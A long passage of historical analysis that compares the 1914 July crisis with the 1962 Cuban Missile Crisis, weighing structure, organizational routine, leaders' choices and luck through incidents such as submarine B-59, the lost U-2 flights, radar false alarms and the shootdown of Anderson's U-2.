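Historians also disagree with Levy about what Germany wanted. Fischer and his followers believe that German leaders preferred a continental war to a local one, while those who see the war as an accident believe they preferred a local war or a negotiated peace. Herwig (2011) argues in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?* that small groups of men in each capital chose war deliberately and understood the dangers. If so, the comparison is between a war that some leaders were willing to start and a crisis in which neither leader wanted war. In *The Outbreak of the First World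 War*, Levy and Vasquez quote the historian Paul Kennedy's warning that the war offers enough data to support "any a priori hypothesis" a strategist might have.

### The wrong turn in Sarajevo

The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow thinks the First World War was much less likely than it seems in hindsight. In his chapter for Goertz and Levy, he describes three largely separate chains of events that happened to coincide in 1914. Germany feared that Russia's new railways and larger army would soon make it impossible to defeat France and Russia one at a time. Austria-Hungary felt threatened by Serbia, which had doubled its territory in the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913. Russia had backed down in a crisis over Bosnia in 1909, and its leaders had resolved not to do so again. Lebow estimates that these conditions overlapped for only about two years.

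Even then, he argues, war needed a suitable trigger, and the assassination that provided it was a fluke. One attacker had already thrown a bomb at Franz Ferdinand's car that morning and missed. The archduke's driver later followed the cars ahead into the wrong street and stopped to back up where another conspirator, Gavrilo Princip, was standing. The murder removed the most influential opponent of war in Vienna, outraged both emperors, and helped Bethmann win over the German socialists, without whose support he would not have risked war. Few other provocations could have done all of this.

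Structural theorists usually reply that some other incident would have had the same effect. Bundy made the same point about a Viet Cong attack at Pleiku in 1965, which gave the Johnson administration a reason to bomb North Vietnam. "Pleikus are streetcars," he said, meaning another would soon come along. Levy accepts much of Lebow's analysis but draws the opposite conclusion. German generals also expected their advantage to disappear by about 1917, and Levy thinks they would have pushed their government to find another pretext before then.

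Lebow and Levy disagree mainly about how often a usable pretext would have appeared. If the chance of a pretext appearing and leading to war was 10 per cent a year, the chance over three years would have been about 27 per cent. At 30 per cent a year, it would have been about 66 per cent. Lebow's best evidence for a low figure is that Austria-Hungary considered attacking Serbia in December 1912 and twice in 1913 and decided against it each time. Levy answers that German fear of Russia was still growing, so the earlier restraint would not have lasted.

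Lebow's argument weakens determinism, but it also gives us less reason to credit Kennedy with the peaceful outcome in 1962. If a wrong turn could decide whether Europe went to war in 1914, a similar accident could have decided the missile crisis. Kennedy and Khrushchev might have handled their crisis no better than the leaders of 1914 did and had better luck.

### Nuclear weapons and other objections

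The most serious objection to this comparison is that a structural theory can explain both outcomes. The nuclear revolution thesis implies that war was more likely in 1914, when leaders could still hope to win, than in 1962, whoever was in office. Allison quotes Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist, who thought the First World War came entirely from fear of a change in the European balance of power. Morgenthau's account of 1914 and the nuclear account of 1962 are both structural, and the peaceful outcome in Cuba contradicts neither.

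An earlier study by the Stanford group, summarized by Holsti and colleagues, gives this objection some support. It found that German leaders declared war even though they believed they were militarily weaker. Ordinary fear of defeat did not hold them back, so restraint in 1962 may need a stronger explanation, and nuclear weapons are the obvious candidate. But the same finding shows that leaders sometimes fight against their own judgment of the odds, so we should be less sure that fear of retaliation would restrain everyone.

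There are also too few cases for the number of possible causes. The table comparing the two crises lists eight factors. If each could take only two values, there would be 256 possible combinations, and we have observed two. The crises differ in several respects, including weapons, military timetables and the number of governments involved. Any of these, or the leaders themselves, could explain the difference in outcome, and no statistical method can separate them with two observations.

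The cases are also not independent, because Kennedy and Rusk both knew Tuchman's account of 1914. If the memory of 1914 made the 1962 crisis safer, part of the difference between them came from the order in which they happened. That would still be evidence against the strictest form of determinism, because leaders would have learned to resist pressures that overcame their predecessors. But it would not show that Kennedy was wiser than the leaders of 1914, who had no comparable disaster to learn from.

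The comparison can refute the simple claim that a short deadline, alliance commitments, public threats and armies preparing to fight are together enough to cause a war between great powers. All of these were present in October 1962, and no war followed. The comparison cannot show how much of the difference in outcome came from nuclear weapons, the leaders or luck.

### Better comparisons

A better test would use crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so that the weapons could not explain every difference. Four later cases are useful for different reasons:

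- **1969:** Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border when China had only a small nuclear force. If mutual vulnerability is what restrains leaders, this crisis should have been harder to control than one between two states with secure forces.
- **1973:** The United States raised its nuclear alert during a war between Israel, which it was arming, and Egypt and Syria, which the Soviet Union was arming. The American and Soviet arsenals were by then roughly equal, so the case bears on whether American superiority had decided the outcome in 1962.
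- **1983:** Some Soviet officials may have feared that a NATO exercise was cover for a real attack, while most Western leaders did not know there was a crisis. Deliberate bargaining between leaders can explain little about how it ended.
- **1999:** India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Their armies killed hundreds of each other's soldiers, so nuclear weapons did not prevent fighting, though they may have helped to limit it.

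None of these crises led to nuclear war, so researchers cannot use them to compare crises that led to nuclear war with crises that did not. They would have to compare something that did vary, such as how many soldiers died or how far each side raised its alert. The five peaceful endings, including 1962, also do not show that the danger was small. If each crisis had independently carried a 45 per cent chance of nuclear war, all five would still have ended without one about 5 per cent of the time.

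The Balkan crises of 1912 and 1913 would be a closer match for July 1914 than October 1962 is. They involved the same great powers, largely the same alliances and no nuclear weapons, but did not lead to war among those powers. Levy and Lebow both use these crises but disagree about what had changed by 1914. Levy emphasizes Germany's growing incentive to fight before Russia became stronger, while Lebow gives more weight to the archduke's assassination. A systematic study could examine how seriously German leaders were considering war in the months just before the assassination. Evidence that they were already looking for a pretext would strengthen Levy's explanation, while evidence that they changed their minds only after the assassination would strengthen Lebow's.

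## What the close calls show about routine, restraint and luck

A driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. Accidents also happened during the crisis in October 1962, including a lost spy plane and a false report of a missile heading for Florida, but none of them led to war. Researchers use the term "close call" for an event that could have led to the use of a nuclear weapon but did not. The close calls are evidence of restraint if people and organizations handled them well. If chance decided the outcomes, nobody deserves much credit for the peace, and the situation did not guarantee it either.

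### Submarine B-59

On 1 October four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Bay for Cuba, each carrying 22 torpedoes, one of them nuclear. The US Navy did not know about the nuclear torpedoes. By 27 October American ships and aircraft had surrounded one of the submarines, B-59, in the Sargasso Sea. Its batteries were almost flat, the air inside had reached 45 to 50°C, and men were fainting.

The Americans dropped practice depth charges, about as powerful as hand grenades, to signal submarines to surface. Some sailors thought these too weak. According to Blanton's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be*, John Peterson, who had served on one of the destroyers, said at the 2002 Havana conference that the crew packed grenades into toilet-paper tubes. The cardboard held the pins in place until it fell apart deep underwater, next to the submarine.

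B-59 surfaced that night without firing. In the popular version, the submarine's captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to use the nuclear torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, refused to let him. The men who described the incident disagree about when the danger came and what ended it.

| Source | Where he was | Moment of danger | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vadim Orlov, head of the radio-intercept team | Inside B-59 | Underwater, after an unusually strong explosion | Savitsky calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and surfaced |
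| Arkhipov | On the conning tower | On the surface, when an aircraft fired past the submarine | Savitsky, briefly blinded by a searchlight, saw that the shots were not aimed at him |
| Ryurik Ketov, captain of another submarine | Not aboard | On the surface | A signals officer blocked the ladder, and Arkhipov called Savitsky back |
| Anatoly Leonenko, a torpedo officer | Inside B-59 | Underwater, then again on the surface | The signals officer got stuck, and Arkhipov saw the Americans signalling an apology |

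The National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov* gives the most dramatic version. Orlov remembered Savitsky ordering an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo and shouting, "We're going to blast them now!" The historian Serhii Plokhy brought Leonenko's account to English readers in a book summarized by the campaigning newspaper Peace News.

Arkhipov spoke publicly about the incident only once. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Arkhipov, 1997), he told a Moscow audience that American aircraft had flown 20 to 30 metres above the tower and fired more than 300 shells. Savitsky's instructions let him use conventional weapons without an order from Moscow only if someone attacked the submarine, so his authority to fire depended on whether he took the gunfire for an attack. Arkhipov thought Savitsky might instinctively have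 ordered a dive, after which nobody aboard would have asked whether the aircraft had been aiming at them. "That is war," he said. He did not mention any order about the nuclear torpedo, or his own part in the incident.

Kornbluh's colleagues at the National Security Archive read the talk as implicit confirmation that Savitsky could have used the torpedo. Arkhipov's silence is weak evidence for that, and he had reason to be guarded, since he thought the newspaper that broke the story was trying to discredit the Soviet armed forces. The submarine commanders' draft report of December 1962 doesn't mention the incident. The historian Sergey Radchenko points out in Meduza's *Closer now than ever* (2024) that the papers Russia's defence ministry released in 2022 don't mention it either. He finds the evidence for the story unconvincing, though he accepts that a report from the submarine may still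 exist.

*The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea* (Voorhees, 2023) compares nine published accounts and concludes that no participant should be called "the man who saved the world" and that the peaceful ending was not good luck. The first conclusion seems right, because even Orlov describes Savitsky regaining his temper and making the decision after talking to two colleagues. The second depends on whose account we believe. Svetlana Savranskaya, who works with Kornbluh at the archive, has said that two other officers would have had to confirm a launch. That requirement was a deliberate safeguard, but it was by chance that a man with a searchlight got stuck on a ladder.

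Several men who were aboard remembered Savitsky giving an order about the nuclear torpedo, so he probably gave one. How close the crew came to firing is much less certain. Orlov said Savitsky summoned the officer responsible for the torpedo, but in Ketov's version the order never reached that officer. It is also unclear whether B-59's crew knew the depth charges were signals. Peace News says the crew received the American message about the signals before diving on 25 October, but the historian Michael Dobbs, whose findings appear in History News Network's *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers* (2020), concluded that Moscow never passed the message on.

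### The U-2 over Siberia

On the same day, Captain Charles Maultsby flew a U-2 from Alaska towards the North Pole to collect air samples from Soviet nuclear tests, and lost his way. *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Dobbs, 2008) describes a 1,000-mile detour that included ninety minutes over the Soviet Far East. Soviet MiGs took off to intercept him, and American F-102s to escort him home. The F-102s carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, which Blanton describes as standard procedure during the alert.

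Accounts differ on why the MiGs did not shoot. Katzenstein (2025) writes in *The Missiles of 1962* that the U-2 was flying relatively low and the Soviet pilots held their fire at the last moment. According to History News Network, the MiGs could climb only to 60,000 feet and Maultsby was at 70,000. The second account is more plausible, because the U-2 was protected mainly by flying above fighters. If it is correct, we can infer little about the Soviet pilots' restraint from the fact that they did not shoot.

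When Kennedy heard about the flight, he said, "There's always some son of a bitch that doesn't get the word." Khrushchev later warned him that such an intrusion could "push us to a fateful step".

Nobody disputes that the flight happened, but the Air Force has released little about it. Dobbs spent three years requesting records of the flight and received nothing. The official history of Maultsby's unit calls the mission "100 percent successful" and leaves out the detour. The reviewer for History News Network asks whether the flight could have been part of an abandoned first-strike plan, but he offers no direct evidence, and a navigational error explains the known facts well enough.

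### A missile test and two false alarms

The political scientist Scott Sagan found other incidents in American military records and described them in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One took place at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, where the Air Force had begun fitting nuclear warheads to missiles normally used for testing. On 26 October a crew there launched an unarmed long-range missile across the Pacific because the test had been scheduled before the crisis. A Soviet observer who knew about the warheads but not the schedule might have mistaken the launch for the start of an attack. The incident is a clear example of an unchecked routine, but it is weak evidence that war was near because nobody has shown that the Soviets noticed the launch.

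The night before, a sentry at a base near Duluth, Minnesota, had mistaken a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He fired at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also alerted other airfields in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm wrongly rang the bell that meant war had begun. Pilots ran to their nuclear-armed interceptors and had started down the runway when an officer drove out in front of them and stopped them.

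The Volk Field aircraft carried nuclear weapons for shooting down bombers and could not have attacked the Soviet Union. The more likely danger was that pilots who believed war had started would mistake an American bomber for a Soviet one and fire on it. That could have caused a nuclear explosion over the United States, which a frightened government might have taken for a Soviet attack.

On the morning of 28 October, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit near Tampa, Florida. Someone had loaded a training tape that simulated a launch from Cuba just as a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators confused the two. Another facility normally gave them advance notice of satellites, but the Air Force had reassigned it to watch for Soviet missile tests. The operators worked out what had gone wrong only after the predicted moment of impact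 passed with no explosion.

The evidence for these three incidents comes from military records rather than decades-old memories, so there is little doubt that they occurred. It is much harder to say what would have happened if nobody had stopped the interceptors or if the Moorestown report had lasted longer.

### The launch order on Okinawa

A more alarming story comes from John Bordne, an Air Force veteran who served with a nuclear cruise missile unit on Okinawa. In a 2015 account in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he said that his crew received a correctly coded order to launch in the early hours of 28 October. The senior officer, Captain William Bassett, was suspicious because the alert had not reached its highest level and because some of the targets were outside the Soviet Union. He queried the order and was ordered to stand down. According to Bordne, Bassett also sent armed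 men to stop a lieutenant at another launch site who wanted to obey the launch order.

If this story is true, the incident was probably the closest call of the crisis, because the order had already passed every check designed to stop a false one. But Bassett died before the story appeared, and no one has produced a document confirming it. Other veterans of the missile units have said that it did not happen. Estimates of the danger in 1962 should not depend on it.

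### General Power's uncoded message

The alert could also have gone wrong. When the Strategic Air Command moved to DEFCON 2 on 24 October, its commander, General Thomas Power, spoke to his units without code over an open radio channel, where Soviet listeners could hear him. He told them that the situation was serious and that they should follow their plans calmly and check anything they were unsure of. Kennedy had approved the alert, but Power decided for himself to announce it this way.

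Theodore Voorhees's book on the crisis, which History News Network reviews, treats the alert as Kennedy's unmistakable signal to Moscow of the danger it had created. The alert may have worked as a signal, but Power's open broadcast could also have convinced Soviet commanders that an attack was coming, and Kennedy did not choose to take that risk. The broadcast also fits poorly with the view that organizations simply follow their routines, because Power departed from normal practice on his own initiative.

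### Normal accidents and high reliability

Sagan used incidents like these to test two theories of how organizations handle dangerous technology. According to normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in the 1980s, a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its operators are. Complexity here means that the system's parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one failure leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to intervene.

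High reliability theory comes from research on organizations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few disasters. According to the theory, an organization can prevent serious accidents if its leaders put safety first and provide backup systems, if it trains the people on the spot to make decisions, and if it learns from its mistakes.

America's nuclear forces were a hard test for normal accident theory, because they had never caused an accidental war. According to Katzenstein's summary, Sagan found strong evidence for both theories but sided with normal accident theory, because the organizations actively resisted learning from their own errors. In a small example of this, the written history of Maultsby's unit called the mission a complete success, and officers who read only that would have had no reason to change anything.

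The Moorestown report illustrates the complexity Perrow meant. It arose from a training tape, a passing satellite and a reassigned warning facility, each harmless on its own. The reassignment was itself a safety measure, intended to give more warning of Soviet launches. At Duluth, an alarm system meant to protect nuclear weapons from saboteurs nearly caused nuclear-armed aircraft to take off.

The facts of an accident in January 1961 can support either theory. A B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two bombs went through most of the steps towards detonation. By Katzenstein's account, three safety mechanisms failed and a fourth, a low-voltage switch, held. A believer in high reliability could say that engineers install four mechanisms for this reason. But the same type of switch failed more than twenty times over the next two decades, so the safety margin was smaller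 than it looked.

Neither theory predicts how often an accident will turn into a war. Normal accident theory predicts that alarms and aircraft will go wrong, as they did, but not that a president will launch missiles because of a false report. Nothing in the records shows that Kennedy came close to doing so. Sagan's evidence is therefore much stronger against the idea that leaders had full control than it is for the idea that war was likely.

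### What ten small risks add up to

Suppose that the crisis included ten incidents, each with an independent 1 in 100 chance of starting a nuclear war. The chance that at least one of them would have done so is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent

If the chance in each case was 1 in 1,000, the total falls to 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1 per cent. We cannot tell from the records which figure is closer to the truth, and two estimates of the danger from Kennedy and his adviser Bundy differ even more. Sorensen wrote in 1965 that Kennedy had put the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war at between one in three and even. Bundy later suggested about 1 in 100.

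The ten incidents would together reach Kennedy's range if each had a 4 to 7 per cent chance of leading to war. But Kennedy was mostly thinking of what Khrushchev might decide, and he knew nothing about B-59's torpedo. Bundy thought the risk was small because both leaders were prudent and had final control of their weapons. Sagan accepted that Kennedy may have been prudent but denied that he had "unchallenged final control over U.S. nuclear weapons". Neither Kennedy nor Bundy calculated his number, and Radchenko argues in Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that nobody can put a number on something that did not happen.

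A single incident also has to pass through several steps before it leads to general war. Suppose Savitsky had a 1 in 10 chance of firing the torpedo, with an even chance that the United States would have answered with nuclear weapons and an even chance that general war would have followed. The risk of general war from B-59 would be 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5 per cent. If the chance of firing was 1 in 100, the risk would be 0.25 per cent. Engelsberg Ideas quotes another historian who judged the chance of war from Savitsky's actions "exceedingly small". Even if that is right, the torpedo could still have been dangerously close to use.

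The assumption of independence is certainly wrong, but it is not obvious whether it makes the total risk look too high or too low. The incidents had a common cause, the alert, and the danger of each depended on how nervous the two governments were. If there was a 90 per cent chance that both governments were calm enough for no incident to start a war, and a 10 per cent chance that they were so tense that each incident had a 1 in 10 chance of starting one, the average risk per incident would still be 1 per cent. The total risk would be only about 6.5 per cent, however, because the danger would be concentrated in the tense case.

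The incidents could also have made each other worse. When the Moorestown report came in, neither side had used a nuclear weapon against the other. If B-59 had destroyed an aircraft carrier the night before, officers would have been much more likely to believe that a missile was heading for Tampa. An estimate of the overall risk that treats each incident separately may therefore be too low.

### Why survivors' records mislead

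A long list of harmless incidents does not show that such incidents are safe. If one of them had caused a full nuclear war, there might have been no historians left to record it. Anyone able to study the record will therefore find that no incident on it ended in catastrophe, whether the risks were large or small.

Even without this problem, ten peaceful endings would be weak evidence about small risks. If each incident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing war, all ten would end peacefully 99 per cent of the time, and at 1 in 100 they would still do so 90 per cent of the time. The peaceful record is strong evidence only against very high risks, such as an even chance of war each time, which would produce ten peaceful endings about once in a thousand tries.

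The list is also incomplete. The submarine commanders kept quiet about B-59 for nearly forty years, and there may be other Soviet incidents that nobody has revealed. But some of the stories on the list may be exaggerated. Radchenko thinks that historians have an incentive to dramatize, partly because the public wants drama and partly because warning people about nuclear war seems responsible.

### Safeguards or luck

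The French strategist Bruno Tertrais has made the fullest case that the danger is exaggerated. His *"On the brink"—really?* (2017) examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents since 1945. He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had behaved prudently, and he rejected the claim that luck had prevented a catastrophe. The incidents of October 1962 partly support him. An officer stopped the interceptors at Volk Field, Savitsky consulted his colleagues, and nobody retaliated for the Moorestown report. The United States did not attack even after Soviet officers shot down a U-2 over Cuba.

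However, the number of cases is weaker evidence than it seems. If each of Tertrais's 49 events had carried an independent 1 per cent chance of nuclear war, there would still have been about a 61 per cent chance that none of them led to one. His argument therefore has to rest on the details of how each event ended.

*Too Close for Comfort*, which the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas co-wrote for the London research institute Chatham House, instead draws on declassified documents and interviews to argue that the world has been lucky. In later work, Pelopidas has objected that scholars often mention luck but then explain the outcome as if people had been in control. On this view, prudence cannot be the whole explanation when leaders did not know what was happening. Kennedy did not know about Savitsky's torpedo, so his caution could not restrain Savitsky.

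Many recent historians agree with Pelopidas about 1962. Plokhy, in *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think*, credits the escape above all to "sheer luck". Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, describes a shift from early accounts of brilliant management to later ones of miscalculation, late compromise and good fortune. Some sceptics of nuclear alarmism also make an exception for this crisis. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since 1962, which implies that there was one then.

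People disagree partly because "luck" is vague. The word can be made more precise by asking whether an incident would still have ended safely if some irrelevant detail had been different. By this test the blocked ladder was luck, but a rule that two more officers must confirm a launch is a safeguard, because it would work whoever was standing on the ladder. Volk Field falls in between, because a trained officer recognized the mistake but might have been too far from the runway to reach it. At Moorestown, commanders could wait to see whether Tampa exploded, so the system could tolerate a false report of a single missile.

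By this test, both safeguards and luck helped keep the peace. Tertrais is right that trained people often stopped mistakes from spreading, but in the cases that depended most on chance, better-placed officials often did not know there was anything to stop.

### How the four explanations read the incidents

Those who think nuclear weapons forced both sides to be careful can point out that neither government treated an accident as a reason for war. Voorhees even writes of "the essential inevitability of the actual outcome". His reviewer answers that if the thirteen days happened a hundred times, it is almost inconceivable that they would always end peacefully. The B-59 incident is a particular problem for Voorhees's position, because fear of starting a nuclear war restrains a captain only while he believes war can still be avoided. B-59's captain, Savitsky, reportedly thought it might already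 have begun.

Model II is best at explaining how the incidents arose. The Vandenberg crew kept to its schedule, the F-102s carried the weapons the alert plan prescribed, and the Navy hunted submarines as it had practised. Model II is less helpful for explaining why the incidents ended safely, since several ended when someone departed from procedure or questioned what he had heard.

Model III explains little about events that lasted only minutes. It may explain some of the arrangements behind them, such as how much freedom civilian officials gave the Navy, and some of the secrecy afterwards.

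Leaders' choices can explain the incidents that leaders knew about, such as Maultsby's flight, but they affected the others only indirectly. Kennedy created more opportunities for accidents when he put bombers and interceptors on alert, but his decision not to attack Cuba made it less likely that anyone would mistake an accident for part of a war. People much lower in the chain of command, including Arkhipov and the officer at Volk Field, made the choices that affected these incidents most directly.

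New records could help to decide between these readings. B-59's log, or a report from the officer in charge of its nuclear torpedo, could show whether the confirmation rule stopped a launch or whether no order reached the point where the rule applied. Luck would be a more plausible explanation if the crew had begun to prepare the weapon before someone happened to see the American signal. Soviet air-defence records from 27 October could show whether anyone took Maultsby's U-2 for the start of an attack. If commanders recognized a lost aircraft at once, the incident was less dangerous than it looks. If they argued about it, a record of the argument would show whether fear, procedure or one person's judgement prevailed.

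On the American side, McNamara ordered an investigation of Maultsby's flight, and the report was still classified when History News Network published its review. A log of the messages sent to Okinawa could confirm or refute Bordne's story. Some evidence is permanently lost, because in 1974 the Joint Chiefs ordered the tapes of their meetings destroyed, and Blanton reports that only 31 pages of notes survive from the crisis period.

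## How pressure, routine and choice combined on 27 October 1962

Kennedy could not influence most of the accidents of October 1962 because he did not hear about them in time. But when a U-2 was lost over eastern Cuba on 27 October, he learned of it that afternoon, and his advisers expected him to respond. Both governments left documents about the incident, so we can follow it from a scheduled flight to a presidential decision.

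### Anderson's flight

Any president facing half-finished missile sites would have wanted photographs of them. Khrushchev had already hidden the missiles once, and Kennedy needed to know whether crews were still working on the sites to bargain or attack sensibly. The Strategic Air Command ran a schedule of flights to take the photographs, and on 27 October it sent Major Rudolf Anderson on one of them.

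According to the National Security Archive (2008), an American intelligence ship, the *Oxford*, detected Soviet target-tracking radar near Havana soon after midnight, a clear sign that the Soviets were preparing to fire on aircraft. Planners cancelled three other U-2 flights at the last moment but let Anderson's go ahead. While he was over the island, the crew of another American aircraft picked up the radar that guides missiles to their targets. They reported it to Washington under an Air Force procedure, but they had no means of warning Anderson, and the Air Force had no procedure for relaying the warning to him.

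If planners had cancelled Anderson's flight too, he would have survived, but another clash would probably have followed soon. In the transcripts published as *October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight, 1987), McNamara reports that eight low-level aircraft set out that day. Two turned back with mechanical trouble, and four of the other six met gunfire.

### The officers who fired

Soviet commanders in Cuba expected an American attack. On the evening of 26 October, Castro visited their headquarters and persuaded them to switch on their air-defence radar, arguing that they could not "remain blind". Dobbs recounts that Castro had also ordered his own forces to fire on American aircraft.

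*Memorandum from S. P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962) traces Anderson's route over Camagüey, Manzanillo and Guantánamo, which took about 80 minutes. Soviet troops had just moved nuclear cruise missiles to within 15 miles of the American base at Guantánamo, and the generals feared that he had photographed them. Almost any commander would have wanted to stop those pictures from reaching Washington.

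Generals Stepan Grechko, who commanded the air defences, and Leonid Garbuz, a deputy to Pliyev, were following the flight. They telephoned Pliyev, but his aide said he was unavailable. HistoryNet suggests he may have been too ill with kidney disease to take the call. Garbuz later recalled that they tried several times and had no time to reach Moscow. Grechko then said, "let's take responsibility ourselves." Their order went through a regimental headquarters to a battery near Banes, which fired two missiles.

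Klein writes in an article for the History Channel's website that only Pliyev could authorize a launch. But Garbuz said that Pliyev had repeatedly asked Malinovsky for permission to shoot down spy planes and had received no answer, so Pliyev may not have thought the decision was his. Training and procedure explain how the crews tracked the aircraft and why they obeyed at once, but not why Grechko acted without approval. If Pliyev had taken the call, he might have agreed or kept waiting for Malinovsky. A delay of a few minutes could have saved Anderson, who had already turned back towards Florida.

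Moscow's reaction was surprisingly mild. The report to Khrushchev gave the officers' reason for firing but did not mention that they had acted on their own. That afternoon Malinovsky sent Pliyev a telegram saying only that he had been "too hasty", because an agreement was emerging. History News Network's *October 27, 1962*, however, describes Khrushchev as furious and says he banned further firing without his direct order. The telegram suggests that Malinovsky, at least, objected more to the timing than to the disobedience.

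### The plan to hit back

On 23 October, four days earlier, Kennedy had approved a contingency plan for the loss of a U-2, according to JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* (1962). If hostile fire had clearly brought down the aircraft, his advisers would recommend immediate retaliation against the missile site most likely responsible. The State Department's *Memorandum of meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* records Taylor saying that eight attack aircraft on alert could destroy such sites within two hours.

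The Joint Chiefs had wanted to wait longer before retaliating. The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JSC meetings, October 23* show them agreeing to continue one or two flights a day until the Soviets shot down a second U-2. If they then judged the losses unacceptable, they would attack all the anti-aircraft missile sites. The White House sent them different guidance. Some of the pressure to retaliate on 27 October therefore came from a choice Kennedy and his civilian advisers had made on 23 October.

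History News Network says Taylor reminded Kennedy of his agreement to retaliate immediately. The minutes support a weaker version, in which Kennedy would receive a recommendation and decide for himself. McNamara could decide only if the president was unavailable and the evidence of hostile Cuban action was very clear. On the 27 October recording, McNamara says the advisers want "an excuse to go in tomorrow" and attack the missile battery, so he might have ordered the attack if Kennedy had been out of reach. But the requirement that the hostile action be Cuban might have stopped him, since the advisers assumed Soviet crews operated the missiles.

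The Chiefs still opposed a small reprisal after Anderson's death. In the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27*, LeMay says that attacking one site would invite retaliation and that the United States had "little to gain and a lot to lose". Wheeler feared that Khrushchev might fire a missile in reply. The Chiefs instead wanted a full air attack by Monday, 29 October, and an invasion a week later.

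### Kennedy's decision to wait

The news reached the ExComm during its late-afternoon meeting. One official said it was "not any accident" for a Russian crew to fire. Bundy and Blight identify him as U. Alexis Johnson of the State Department, while History News Network names Gilpatric. Thompson thought Moscow had increased both its demands and its use of force. Both men were treating a local commander's decision as evidence of Khrushchev's intentions, the mistake Allison and Zelikow warn about. McNamara was more careful and admitted he did not know how to interpret the firing.

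Taylor and McNamara wanted to attack the site the next morning. Bundy asked whether the Air Force could do it that night, and McNamara replied that it was too late, so Kennedy had a few more hours to think even if he had wanted to attack at once. At the nine o'clock meeting he chose to wait longer, until the following afternoon, to see whether Khrushchev or U Thant replied. He saw no point in starting to "sort of half do it". If the Soviets fired again and sent no satisfactory answer, he was inclined to attack all the anti-aircraft missile sites on Monday.

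Kennedy postponed retaliation, though people often describe this as a decision not to retaliate. Bundy (1962) noted in *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27* that the response would depend on the next day's flights and on the replies from U Thant and Khrushchev. JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) shows Kennedy calling up 24 air reserve squadrons, with 14,000 people, for a possible invasion. That evening his brother Robert warned the Soviet ambassador that the military was demanding a reprisal, adding, according to Dobrynin (1962) in *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*, that the government would have to meet the demand.

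A dawn attack on the battery would probably have killed Soviet soldiers about two hours before Malinovsky told Pliyev to start dismantling the long-range missiles. Khrushchev told his colleagues that day that he had ordered a retaliatory strike if the Americans attacked, but he may not have meant an attack on a single battery. He might also have accepted the loss and not retaliated, as Kennedy had so far done after Anderson's death.

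McNamara warned that a full attack on Cuba would almost certainly lead to an invasion, and that the Soviets would then probably attack the Jupiters in Turkey. In his view, NATO would have to reply, at a minimum by striking Soviet warships or naval bases in the Black Sea, which he called "damned dangerous". Kennedy's postponement did not rule out these events, but it gave Khrushchev time to end the crisis before they could begin.

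Another president might have waited too. While Kennedy was out of the room, Lyndon Johnson worried that low-level night flights dropping flares would provoke "some crazy Russian captain". JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) also records him asking why the United States should not trade the missiles in Turkey if it was prepared to give them up anyway. These remarks are weak evidence of what he would have ordered as president, but they suggest that Kennedy was not the only one in the group looking for a way to avoid a strike.

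### Whether routines are a kind of structure

Allison wrote his 1968 paper partly to challenge scholars like Morgenthau, who thought a rational account of foreign policy showed continuity no matter who was in office. In Model II, two governments in the same international position can behave differently because their organizations have different routines. To that extent, the model contradicts the claim that the international system determines what states do.

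An explanation based on organizational routines can also be deterministic, with the causes inside the government. Allison wrote that a government's behaviour in any instance is "determined primarily by routines established in these organizations prior to that instance". He thought that once organizations had shaped the situation, the leaders' formal choice was "almost always anti-climactic". If so, replacing the president would change little, though replacing the Air Force might change a lot. For example, he thought Tsar Nicholas II could order only full mobilization or none in 1914, because the army could not carry out a partial one.

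The U-2 incident supports part of this argument. Routines sent Anderson over Cuba and placed a working missile battery beneath him. But neither of the day's two most important acts, Grechko's order to fire and Kennedy's refusal to order an immediate reprisal, simply followed an established procedure.

Whether a routine counts as structure depends on who faces it and how much time they have. Anderson could not change the procedures for warning pilots during his flight, so for him they were fixed, although an Air Force general could have rewritten them given a year. Routines also differ from structure in Waltz's sense, because a president cannot abolish anarchy or quickly change the balance of power by giving an order.

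Waltz would not have regarded the incident as a test of his theory. In *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy* (1996), he repeated that his theory explains patterns among states, and that explaining one government's decision requires a different theory that includes its leaders and institutions. This defence is fair, but it means nobody can use his theory to show that Kennedy was bound to wait.

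Other scholars objected to treating structure and decision-makers as separate things. The political scientist Alexander Wendt set out this "agent-structure problem" in a 1987 article. He criticized Waltz for taking states and their interests as given and then asking how their arrangement constrained them. Wendt argued that states and structures produce each other, because governments' actions sustain the structure, which in turn helps shape what kind of governments they are. David Dessler added in 1989 that structure consists partly of rules and resources that people use to act, much as a language both limits what a speaker can say and makes speech possible. People maintain or change the rules by using them.

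Grechko bypassed the man at the head of the chain of command, but he could bring down an aircraft hundreds of miles away only because soldiers obeyed that chain. The reprisal plan is an even better example of how choice, routine and pressure combined. Kennedy's group created it on 23 October, and by 27 October it was putting pressure on them. When news of the shootdown arrived, one of them asked whether they hadn't told the NATO allies they would retaliate.

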